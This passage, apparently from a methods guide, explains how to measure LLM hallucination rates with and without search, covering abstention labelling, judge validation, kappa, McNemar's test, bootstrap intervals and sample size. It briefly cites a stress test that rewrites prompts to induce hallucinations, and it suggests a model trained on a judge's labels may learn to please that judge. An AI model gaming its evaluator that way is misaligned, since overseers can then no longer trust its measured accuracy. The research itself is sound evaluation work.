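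Kalai and colleagues had each of their four larger models answer SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This removed about two-thirds of the errors, whereas discarding hedged answers in the data of Sadi and colleagues would remove a quarter. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that asking twice can reveal uncertainty that models often don't show in their wording.

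### Clarification requests and how raters mislabelled them

If a question leaves out something essential, asking for it is usually the best reply. The five models Sadi and colleagues tested did this or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete prompts. Fourteen of the supposedly complete prompts also had a gap, because they referred to answer options ("Which of the following...") that weren't included. The models abstained in only 9 of their 70 responses to these prompts, and 92% of the answers they gave were wrong.

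The two raters marked most clarification requests as incorrect answers instead of abstentions, and the usual check on labelling did not reveal this. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.853 for correctness, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They gave the same label to 111 of the 120 replies they both scored. In 19 of those, both had marked a clarification request as incorrect, so their shared mistake raised the measured agreement.

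The audit that corrected this, done with help from an AI model, reviewed 468 replies that contained language of clarification or refusal. Of the 247 labels it changed, 238 were on incomplete questions. That left 471 attempted answers to those questions, of which 245 were wrong. If all 238 relabelled replies had originally counted as wrong answers, the error rate would have been

(245 + 238) / (471 + 238) = 483/709 = 68.1%

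instead of 245/471, or 52.0%. The actual earlier figure was a little lower, because the raters had marked a few of the 238 as correct.

The effect on coverage was even larger. The five models received 710 incomplete prompts, and 239 of the replies now count as abstentions. The audit added 238 of these, and the other was an empty reply from a model that had reached its length limit. The raters had therefore labelled none of the clarification requests on incomplete questions as abstentions. By their labels, the models answered 709 of the 710 prompts, but the correct number is 471. Counting the abstentions before analysing the data would have revealed a problem.

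The same mistake would distort a comparison of models with and without search if they ask for clarification more often when they can't look things up. Suppose 30 of the baseline abstentions in the constructed example and 5 of those with search are clarification requests. Marking them all as wrong would give rates of 50.0% without search and 28.8% with it, and inflate the measured benefit of search from 15 points to 21.

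If every clarification request is treated as safe, a model that asks more questions will do better on AA-Omniscience even if it is just as likely to hallucinate once it has the clarification. The OpenAI employee on Hacker News also raised this problem. The researcher can test for it by writing the clarification in advance, sending it to any model that asks, and labelling the second reply. The researcher still records the request as an abstention in the main results and reports a separate error rate for the second replies. A request for information already in the question is also an abstention, but the researcher should count these requests separately because they waste the user's time.

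### The constructed example under different rules

In the constructed example, the model gives 50 hedged wrong answers from memory and 60 with search. The table shows the hallucination rate if each one counts as a full error (the content rule), half an error, or no error (the wording rule). The denominators stay the same in all three cases.

| Weight of a hedged wrong answer | Share of all questions, without and with search | Change | Share of non-correct responses, without and with search | Change |
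|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (content rule) | 42.5%, 27.5% | −15.0 points | 73.9%, 78.6% | +4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 36.3%, 20.0% | −16.3 points | 63.0%, 57.1% | −5.9 points |
| 0 (wording rule) | 30.0%, 12.5% | −17.5 points | 52.2%, 35.7% | −16.5 points |

Search reduces hallucinations as a share of all questions under every rule, and the size of the reduction varies by only 2.5 points between rules. As a share of non-correct responses, however, hallucinations rise under the content rule and fall steeply under the wording rule. This is because search reduces the number of non-correct responses by 39%, from 230 to 140, while the number of hallucinations falls by 35% under the content rule and by 58%, from 120 to 50, under the wording rule. The share rises only if a hedged wrong answer counts as more than about 0.78 of an error.

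Two studies could thus run the same model on the same questions, use the same denominator and reach opposite conclusions about search.

The wording rule also doesn't specify whether a hedged wrong answer counts as an attempt. If it does, selective risk in the baseline run is 120/340, or 35.3%. If it counts as an abstention, the figure is 120/290, or 41.4%. Excluding hedged right answers as well gives 120/270, or 44.4%. Anyone using this rule has to report the denominator.

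The larger benefit under the wording rule may be real. The share of the model's unhedged answers that are wrong falls from 44% without search to 18% with it, so a reader who acts only on unhedged answers is much less likely to act on a wrong one. The content rule doesn't show this improvement.

But a change of style can produce the same pattern. Suppose the search tool didn't change which answers were right, but led the model to add "based on what I found, it may be" to half of its 120 unhedged wrong answers. The measured rate would fall from 30% to 15% under the wording rule and, correctly, would not change under the content rule. To tell the two situations apart, the researcher can check whether right answers also gained hedges, and whether hedged answers in the run with the tool are still wrong more often than unhedged ones.

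### A labelling procedure that keeps all five outcomes

The content rule is the better choice for the main rate in most studies of a tool, because a change in the model's style cannot move it. The wording rule is worth reporting next to it, and a record of all five outcomes supplies both. For each reply, the person or program doing the labelling works through these questions in order:

1. Does the reply commit to an answer? If it only declines, admits ignorance or asks for clarification, the outcome is an abstention, and the record notes which kind. A reply that asks a question but also names a candidate has committed to an answer.
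2. Is the answer right once the hedge is removed? If the reply offers several candidates, a rule fixed in advance decides. For example, the rule might require every candidate to be right.
3. Does a hedge cover that answer? The instructions list the words that count, including borderline ones such as "likely" and "probably", and the labeller copies the phrase into the record. The outcome is now one of the four kinds of attempted answer.
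4. Does the reply contain a false detail beyond the answer itself? The labeller copies it out and leaves the outcome unchanged.
5. Does the reply describe a search? If so, the labeller compares the description with the log.

The list of hedge words needs testing before the main run. When Sadi and colleagues' raters first coded the wording, their kappa was only 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring that column again, they agreed on all 359 shared replies. A model used as a judge may also be inconsistent. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study whose tasks include grading how much an answer hedges, found that models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when nothing of substance in the request had changed.

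Before calculating any rate, the researcher counts the five outcomes in each run and reads a sample of each. An outcome that never appears, such as abstention for the incomplete questions above, suggests that the labellers have misunderstood a category. The six difficult replies are classified below by factual correctness.

| Reply | Outcome on record | Content rule | Wording rule |
|---|---|---|---|
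| "Possibly Haruki Murakami." | Wrong but hedged | Unsafe | Safe |
| "I think it was Jon Fosse." | Correct but hedged | Safe | Safe |
| "My information may be out of date. Haruki Murakami won it and gave his lecture on 7 December." | Wrong, with a false detail | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Jon Fosse, the Swedish novelist." | Correct, with a false detail | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Do you mean the prize for literature or for peace?" | Abstention (clarification) | Safe | Safe |
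| "I searched and found nothing, but my guess is Haruki Murakami." | Wrong but hedged, search claim checked against the log | Unsafe | Safe if the search claim is true |

A study that treats partly right answers as HalluScore does would reclassify "Jon Fosse, the Swedish novelist" as safe under both rules. The false detail is already recorded, so nobody has to relabel the replies.

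## Choosing a classifier and checking it against human labels

Measuring a hallucination rate requires a classifier to apply the labelling rule to every reply. False positives (sound answers labelled as hallucinations) raise the measured rate, and false negatives (hallucinations labelled as sound) lower it. A poor classifier can therefore produce roughly the right rate if its mistakes happen to balance, but they may stop balancing when it labels tool-augmented answers instead of baseline ones.

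### Human raters

Researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they test classifiers, although people make mistakes too. Three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered the same 300 questions, and Valjakka and colleagues had an annotator label the 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator compared every specific claim with a short reference answer and looked up whatever the reference did not settle. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed with the first on 29, or about 10%.

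Raters probably miss more errors when they have more to read. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compare finding a subtle error in an answer based on long documents to finding a needle in a haystack. Their test set, Trivia+, includes source texts of up to about 94,000 characters. They collected up to six labels per answer and asked annotators to mark each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Marking each sentence makes it harder to approve a whole answer at a glance. Extra raters don't help if they all misread the rule, as happened when Sadi and colleagues' raters marked clarification requests as wrong answers.

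Human labelling is also slow. Fan and colleagues recruited two postgraduates to check ten responses containing about 120 claims, which took around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. It is therefore more practical to have people label a sample and a program label everything.

### Matching words and testing entailment

The programs that need the least computation compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. If the reference is "Jon Fosse", the wrong answer "Jon Smith" scores 0.5 because half its words match. A correct sentence of 20 words that includes "Jon Fosse" scores only 0.18 because the other 18 words have no match. Some published studies count an answer as correct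 if it scores above 0.3, which would accept the wrong answer here and reject the correct one.

A better ROUGE-L cut-off helps only a little. Valjakka and colleagues tried every cut-off in steps of 0.01 on their own labelled answers. The best ones lay between 0.03 and 0.07, and even with those, ROUGE-L missed 197 of the 401 hallucinations. At cut-offs that low, a wrong answer can pass by sharing only a word or two with the reference.

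An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, so it can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. The team used one with 11 billion parameters and labelled an answer a hallucination if the model gave less than a 50% probability that the reference implied it. That rule classed 96% of the 900 answers as hallucinations, compared with 45% in the human labels. A reference that reads "Melbourne" doesn't imply that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, so an entailment model may reject a correct answer that includes that fact. Lowering the cut-off to 1%, the best setting for these answers, still left 307 of the 900 labels wrong.

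A classifier trained on examples of hallucinations can score much higher on hallucinations generated for a test than on naturally occurring ones. Chen and colleagues trained such a classifier for HaluEval, a test set whose hallucinations a language model wrote on request. It reached an F1 score of 99.6%, which combines the share of hallucinations a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right. The same method reached only 66% to 69% on test sets of naturally occurring hallucinations, where a judge with no special training was competitive.

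### Judges with a reference answer

A judge can follow any criterion its written instruction describes, so its labels depend heavily on that instruction. Valjakka and colleagues express faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas. Let R be the set of reference answers, c any claim in the model's answer, and y the label, where y = 1 means a hallucination.

- Faithfulness: y = 1 if, for some claim c, R ⊭ c
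- Factual correctness: y = 1 if, for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific enough to check and is false

The symbol ⊨ means "implies", ⊭ means "does not imply" and ¬ means "not". The table applies both formulas to the Nobel question, with "Jon Fosse" as the reference.

| Reply | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Jon Fosse." | Sound | Sound |
| "Jon Fosse, the Norwegian playwright." | Hallucination | Sound |
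| "Jon Fosse, the Swedish novelist." | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Haruki Murakami." | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The criteria give different results only for "Jon Fosse, the Norwegian playwright", which adds a true detail, as the *Middlemarch* answer did by naming Mary Ann Evans. A model with several web pages in its context will probably give many answers like that.

The team gave each of seven judges two instructions. The faithfulness instruction defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids outside knowledge. The correctness instruction says that a detail can be missing from the reference without contradicting it, and that a refusal or a vague answer is not normally a hallucination. The published results give each judge's bias, its hallucination rate minus the human rate. Adding the human rate back gives the rate a study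 using that judge would have reported. Each cell below shows the rate under the faithfulness instruction, then the rate under the correctness instruction.

| Classifier | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0%, 47.0% | 79.3%, 37.7% | 99.0%, 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3%, 44.3% | 44.7%, 35.7% | 54.3%, 52.3% |
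| GPT-5-mini | 67.0%, 42.7% | 57.3%, 34.7% | 89.3%, 53.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.7%, 43.0% | 46.0%, 36.0% | 68.7%, 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.3%, 40.0% | 56.3%, 29.7% | 60.0%, 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7%, 47.0% | 66.3%, 32.7% | 71.3%, 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3%, 20.7% | 59.0%, 22.3% | 58.3%, 12.7% |

The hallucination rates for Mistral-7B's answers range from 12.7% to 99.0%, although every judge read the same 300 answers. Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator considered sound. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to the annotator's rate under both instructions.

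Claude's result doesn't make it a better judge of faithfulness. The human labels follow the correctness criterion, and Claude apparently accepted true extra details even when instructed to reject them, whereas GPT-5.4 seems to have applied the instruction literally. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two differ. A researcher who used Claude with the faithfulness instruction might not notice that the instruction described the wrong criterion until a later study switched judges and the rate nearly doubled.

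A weak judge can reverse a ranking. By the human labels, Gemma-2-9B hallucinated least and Mistral-7B most. When Llama-3-8B judged the answers with the correctness instruction, Gemma had the highest rate and Mistral the lowest, because the judge missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations. All seven judges had earlier passed a check on six simple invented cases, so passing such a check is weak evidence that a judge can classify real answers accurately.

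A classifier's rate can also be nearly correct when many of its labels are wrong. On Llama-3-8B's answers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-7B both produced a rate of 47.0% under the correctness instruction, close to the human 44.7%. But GPT-5.4 mislabelled 33 of the 300 answers and Qwen mislabelled 77. Qwen's 42 false positives and 35 false negatives mostly cancelled out.

### Testing whether the criterion made the difference

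The correctness instruction is much longer than the faithfulness instruction and takes the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the extra guidance might explain its better labels. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues also wrote a long faithfulness instruction with the same layout and a short correctness instruction without the questions. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four instructions, in shuffled order. Based on the human labels, the hallucination rate for the whole set was 44.6%.

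| Criterion | Short instruction | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Factual correctness | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Changing the criterion moved the rate by 29 points with the short instructions and 34 with the long ones, while changing the instructions' length moved it by about five points at most. The longer faithfulness instruction agreed less well with the human labels than the short one. The short correctness instruction defines a hallucination in two sentences, one of which excludes true information missing from the reference. An even more elaborate correctness instruction, tried on all seven judges, brought no consistent improvement.

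In another experiment, the team tested whether the extra detail itself was causing false positives. They took 140 answers that both annotators considered sound and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut each to its core, without adding or rewording anything. Human auditors, who could not see the judge's labels, rejected two of the shortened answers. The other 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

With the short faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers and 32 of the shortened ones, so the false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In one case it rejected a reply that correctly placed the River Yarra in Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, but accepted the same reply with that addition removed. The auditors had checked only that the shortened answers kept the core answer, so extra detail left in them may account for some of the remaining false positives.

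### Judges that search for evidence

A judge following the correctness instruction must rely on its memory to decide whether Jon Fosse is Norwegian. Memory is enough for famous people, but the judge needs evidence to check a long answer about an obscure court ruling.

Many studies use SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Fan and colleagues describe its steps:

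1. A language model splits the response into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, a model writes a search query, taking account of what earlier searches found.
3. A search service returns short excerpts from Google's results.
4. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE never opens the pages it finds. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, it may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous excerpt may lead it to accept a false one. Fan and colleagues designed the judge for their HalluHard benchmark to read the sources:

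1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the team samples five from each response.
2. A planning model searches for the cited source and for evidence. It decides after each search whether it has enough, and stops after five at most. From each search it usually selects up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full.
3. A program divides these texts into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
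4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim is a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

The two postgraduates' labels allowed a comparison of this judge with SAFE and with an OpenAI model that searches the web by itself. Each automatic judge's figure is how often it matched the labels the annotators settled on together.

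| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three do well at establishing that a source exists. HalluHard's judge agrees most with the annotators on whether the source supports the claim, where reading the full text should help, and it costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But its lead over SAFE is about seven claims out of 120. The 120 claims come from ten responses to research questions, and claims in the same response tend to share errors, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

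Such a judge also leaves some claims unchecked. In legal cases, HalluHard's extractor skips claims without a citation, so an uncited falsehood doesn't enter the rate. When a source page won't load, the judge records no hallucination. Researchers have to decide whether such claims stay in the denominator and apply the same rule to the runs with and without search, because a model that can search may cite more or different pages.

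Checking claims one at a time fails when a claim depends on other parts of the reply. A judge that sees one line of code can't tell that the function it calls was defined earlier, and may conclude that the model invented it. Fan and colleagues therefore had their judge read each programming answer in full.

If a judge that can search uses the same search engine as the model it is checking, both may also rely on the same wrong page. These false negatives would occur mostly in the tool-augmented run and exaggerate the tool's benefit. For short questions with settled answers, such as those in the constructed example, a judge given a reference answer and told to grade correctness is cheaper and avoids this problem.

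### Strict criteria and strict cut-offs

HalluHard's judge is strict in one sense of the word, which is that it has a strict criterion for what counts as an error. In legal cases, it counts an accurate account of a ruling as a hallucination if the citation gives the wrong page, and it treats a source that supports only part of a claim as not supporting the claim.

A classifier that gives scores needs a cut-off, the score at which an output starts to count as a hallucination. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the factuality of answers from 0 to 10 and counted scores below 5 as hallucinations. An answer with a score of 5 or 6 may still contain an error, and counting those answers too would have raised the rate or left it unchanged.

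By this measure, the team's training method cut the hallucination rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4%. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training data, so Qwen may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. A judge not used in the training would give a cleaner test.

*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of results at several cut-offs. A program repeatedly rewrote prompts to make a model hallucinate, while a judge scored the severity of each response from 0 to 100. The team then compared the worst response with the response to the original prompt.

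| Required increase in score | Share of 1,000 cases that count as a success |
|---|---|
| Any increase | 81.6% |
| At least 10 points | 77.6% |
| At least 20 points | 70.8% |

These figures measure how often the rewriting worked, so they don't indicate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. They vary by 11 points depending only on how success is defined.

A cut-off matters more when many scores lie near it. Of the worst responses, 78.6% scored at least 70 and 75.6% at least 80, so choosing between those thresholds would have little effect. Changing the judge made a larger difference. The average score after rewriting was about 80 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and about 59 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The judge also guided the rewriting, so the two averages cover different responses, but a score of 70 probably doesn't mean the same thing from both judges. Lee and colleagues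 set separate cut-offs for each judge when they sorted responses into no, weak and strong hallucination.

Letting a judge reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate, but can make it worse at a very strict cut-off. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect answers that a supplied text doesn't support. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0%. But with the cut-off set so that Lynx flagged no more than 1% of sound answers, it caught 46.5% of hallucinations without reasoning and 35.4% with it.

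This is probably because reasoning pushes a judge's confidence towards 0% or 100%, even when the judge is wrong, so a high cut-off no longer filters out its mistakes. The pattern has exceptions. On questions about Covid-19, Alibaba's QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning at the 1% setting, compared with 26.6% without it. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%.

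A very strict cut-off suits a filter that blocks answers before users see them, because each false alarm blocks a good answer, but it is a poor choice for measuring a rate. At its default cut-off, Lynx with reasoning caught 82.9% of hallucinations and flagged 17.3% of sound answers. With those error rates, the measured rate for the constructed baseline run would be 45%, compared with a true rate of 42.5%. At the 1% setting, the measured rate would be 16%. A study that only measures a rate therefore has little reason to avoid reasoning judges if it uses a moderate cut-off.

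### What kappa leaves out

Studies often summarise a classifier's quality as kappa, the measure that Sadi and colleagues used for their raters. If p_o is the observed agreement with human labels and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 90.3% of the answers they both labelled. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would have agreed on about 50%, so kappa is (0.903 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.81.

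Kappa doesn't show whether a classifier flags too many answers or too few. On Llama-3-8B's answers, Qwen2.5-7B had a kappa of 0.313 with the faithfulness instruction, and Llama-3-8B itself had 0.303 with the correctness instruction. These kappas are similarly low, but the hallucination rate was 72.7% from Qwen's labels and 20.7% from Llama's.

Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of sound answers and 10% of hallucinations. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are hallucinations and 0.59 if only a tenth are. A tool that removes most hallucinations would therefore lower kappa even if the classifier worked equally well with and without the tool.

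### Validating the classifier on both runs

Error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold for another. With the long correctness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 6.5% of Gemma-2-9B's sound answers in the four-instruction experiment, but 21.1% of Mistral-7B's. Length matters too. Valjakka and colleagues found that the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. A search tool can change both the content and the length of answers, so researchers need to check the classifier on answers from both runs:

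1. Write down the criterion and the rule for hedges, and give them to both the human raters and the judge.
2. Choose questions at random and take both answers to each, one from the baseline run and one from the tool-augmented run.
3. Hide which run each answer came from. Shuffle the answers and remove links and phrases such as "according to my search", unless the criterion concerns citations. Raters should not see the judge's labels either. Asking them afterwards to guess the run shows how well the hiding worked.
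4. Have two people label every answer independently, checking both runs against the same sources. Record how often they agree before they discuss the answers they disagree on.
5. Use some of the labelled questions to improve the judge's instruction and cut-off, and keep the rest to measure its errors.
6. For each run separately, calculate the false-positive rate as a share of the sound answers and the false-negative rate as a share of the hallucinations.

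Removing phrases about the search can also remove a hedge, as in "based on what I found, it may be". Raters can label the answers first, then code the hedges from the full text.

In a hypothetical example, raters label the model's answers with and without search for 200 of the 400 questions, excluding any questions used to adjust the judge. The raters find hallucinations at the same rates as in the full set, but the judge tends to reject the longer answers that the model gives with search.

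| Measure | Baseline run | Tool-augmented run | Runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations according to raters | 85/200 = 42.5% | 55/200 = 27.5% | 140/400 = 35.0% |
| False positives | 6/115 = 5.2% | 22/145 = 15.2% | 28/260 = 10.8% |
| False negatives | 8/85 = 9.4% | 5/55 = 9.1% | 13/140 = 9.3% |
| Hallucinations according to the judge | 83/200 = 41.5% | 72/200 = 36.0% | 155/400 = 38.8% |
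| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Search lowers the hallucination rate by 15 points according to the raters' labels, but by only 5.5 according to the judge's. The combined kappa of 0.78 is almost as high as the 0.81 between Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators, and the combined error rates look tolerable. Only the separate columns show that the judge flags sound answers about three times as often in the run with search as in the run without it.

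These error rates are uncertain, especially where hallucinations are rare. Five misses out of 55 are compatible with a true false-negative rate from about 4% to 20%. Labelling a larger share of the answers that the judge flagged finds more hallucinations efficiently, but the sample is then no longer random. If raters label half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the others, each labelled unflagged answer must count five times as much as each labelled flagged one in the error rates.

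## Calculating the tool's effect and correcting for classifier error

A study can misjudge a tool's effect because of which questions happened to be sampled, or because the classifier mislabelled some answers. Asking more questions reduces the sampling error but not the labelling error. The simplest approach is therefore to calculate the effect from accurate labels first, then work out how a classifier's mistakes would change it.

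### The paired comparison

In a paired design, every question has two labels, one from each run. The table groups the 400 constructed questions by both labels. Hedged wrong answers count as wrong, and abstentions count as "not wrong".

| | Wrong with search | Not wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without search | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not wrong without search | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| Total | 110 | 290 | 400 |

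Search removed an error on 90 questions and introduced one on 30, so it lowered the hallucination rate by (90 − 30)/400, or 15 percentage points. The other 280 questions have the same label in both runs, so they don't affect the difference.

The 120 questions whose label changed are the discordant pairs. If search made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b for the errors removed and c for the errors introduced:

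(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 120 = 30

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, in 5% of studies. It would reach 30 in about 4 studies out of 100 million.

Software packages use different versions of the test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At the 5% threshold, the version above gave a false alarm at most 5.4% of the time. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, never exceeded 3.7%, but it is so conservative that it misses real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In a cancer study where 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035.

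Chandrahas' *evalci* (2026), a free library for comparing language models, uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and a version with a continuity correction above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. With 120 discordant pairs the choice hardly matters, since the continuity correction lowers the statistic from 30 to 29.

A test doesn't show how large the effect might be, so a study also needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. It comes from the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

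standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(120 − 9) / 400 = 2.6 points

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 15 points gives an interval from 9.8 to 20.2.

Treating the paired runs as separate samples would give a wider interval, from 8.5 to 21.5. Questions that are hard without search tend to be hard with it too, and comparing each question with itself cancels out that shared difficulty. Without pairing, the study would need about 640 questions in each run to be as precise. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two hallucination rates alone, so a study should publish all four counts in the table.

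### Several answers or claims per question

Suppose the researcher asks each question five times in each run. This gives 2,000 pairs of answers, but they aren't independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The researcher therefore calculates one difference per question, the share of wrong answers without search minus the share with it, and then calculates the interval from those 400 differences.

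Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much repetition helps. With K answers per question in each run, the squared standard error of the effect is

(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n

where ω² is how much the effect varies between questions, and σ₁² and σ₂² are how much the answers to one question vary within each run. Repetition shrinks only the σ terms. If these make up half the variance in the constructed example, five answers per question narrow the interval to 11.0 to 19.0. Unlimited repetition would narrow it only to 11.3 to 18.7. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent would give 12.7 to 17.3, which is too narrow.

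Repeating each question can make a comparison much more sensitive when models' answers vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two typical models need to differ by about 11 points on a set of 164 coding problems for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. A search tool may help much more on some questions than on others, which would make ω² larger and repetition less useful than in Wang's comparisons.

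Questions can also be related to each other. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

The bootstrap, a method that simulates new samples from the existing one, handles all these cases:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the 400 in the study, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
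2. For each question drawn, keep everything that belongs to it: both runs, every repeated answer, every paraphrase and every claim.
3. Recalculate both rates and their difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of AI-written analytics code, resamples its 304 queries 4,000 times in this way. If several questions come from the same document, the researcher should resample whole documents rather than individual questions.

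The bootstrap is particularly useful for per-claim rates. A claim in the baseline answer usually has no matching claim in the tool-augmented answer, so McNemar's test cannot compare the two runs claim by claim. Resampling questions still works because each draw gives new totals of false claims and of all claims for each run. The bootstrap also works for selective risk, whose denominator differs between the runs.

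A mixed-effects model is an alternative when several models answer the same questions. It estimates the tool's effect while giving each question its own difficulty and each model its own error rate:

log-odds of a wrong answer = constant + tool effect + question's difficulty + model's tendency to err

The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. Sadi and colleagues found that removing a question's key reference multiplied the odds of an error by 4.12 according to a mixed-effects model, but by only 1.69 when they pooled all the answers. Both figures are correct. The larger one describes the change on a given question, while the smaller one describes the change across a set that includes many questions so easy or so hard that the wording makes little difference. The constructed example has a similar gap between the ratio of discordant pairs, which is 90 to 30, or 3.0,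 and the ratio of the pooled odds, which is only 1.9. Percentage points are harder to misread, so a study that uses a mixed-effects model should convert its result into them.

Sadi and colleagues also ran McNemar's test on these data, in which 97 answers turned wrong and 20 turned right. The test treats the pairs as independent, although up to five of them share a question. The imbalance is so large that it would almost certainly remain significant after correcting for this, and their mixed-effects model, which accounts for shared questions, leads to the same conclusion.

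A researcher can test the whole analysis on data with no real effect by doing the baseline run twice and analysing the second run as though it were the run with the tool. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. If the interval for the tool's effect excludes zero by a wide margin, that would suggest a mistake in the analysis or a change in the model between runs.

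### How many questions a study needs

Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect worth detecting and how often the study should detect it. That chance of detection is the study's power, and 80% is a common target. For a paired study with one answer per question, the approximate number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the effect. The value 1.96 sets the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 sets the power. If 30% of the questions change label and the effect is 5 points, the study needs 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.05², or about 940 questions.

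| Share of discordant pairs | Questions needed for a 5-point effect | Questions needed for a 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 870 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 |
| 30% | 940 | 2,620 |

Solving the formula for the effect gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size will detect 80% of the time. With 400 questions and 30% discordant pairs, this is 7.7 percentage points. A smaller effect can still be significant, but in fewer than 80% of studies.

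The share of discordant pairs matters as much as the number of questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, reports that one technique raised accuracy by 3.0 points and another by 3.5. The 3.0-point gain was stronger evidence because that technique changed far fewer answers.

A pilot with 50 or 100 questions gives a rough estimate of d. Without a pilot, Wang's rule of thumb is to estimate d as p(1 − p), where p is the expected rate in one run. A baseline rate of 42.5% gives 24%, a little below the 30% in the constructed example.

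The researcher can also correct a poor guess partway through the study. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how a clinical trial can count its discordant pairs without revealing which treatment they favour, and adjust the number of patients accordingly. In a study of search, a colleague could tell the researcher that 35 of the first 100 questions changed label, but not in which direction. The researcher could then add questions without being tempted to stop when the result looked good.

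### How classifier errors change the effect

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations it catches, and specificity is the share of sound answers it accepts. The measured hallucination rate combines the hallucinations it catches with the sound answers it wrongly flags:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

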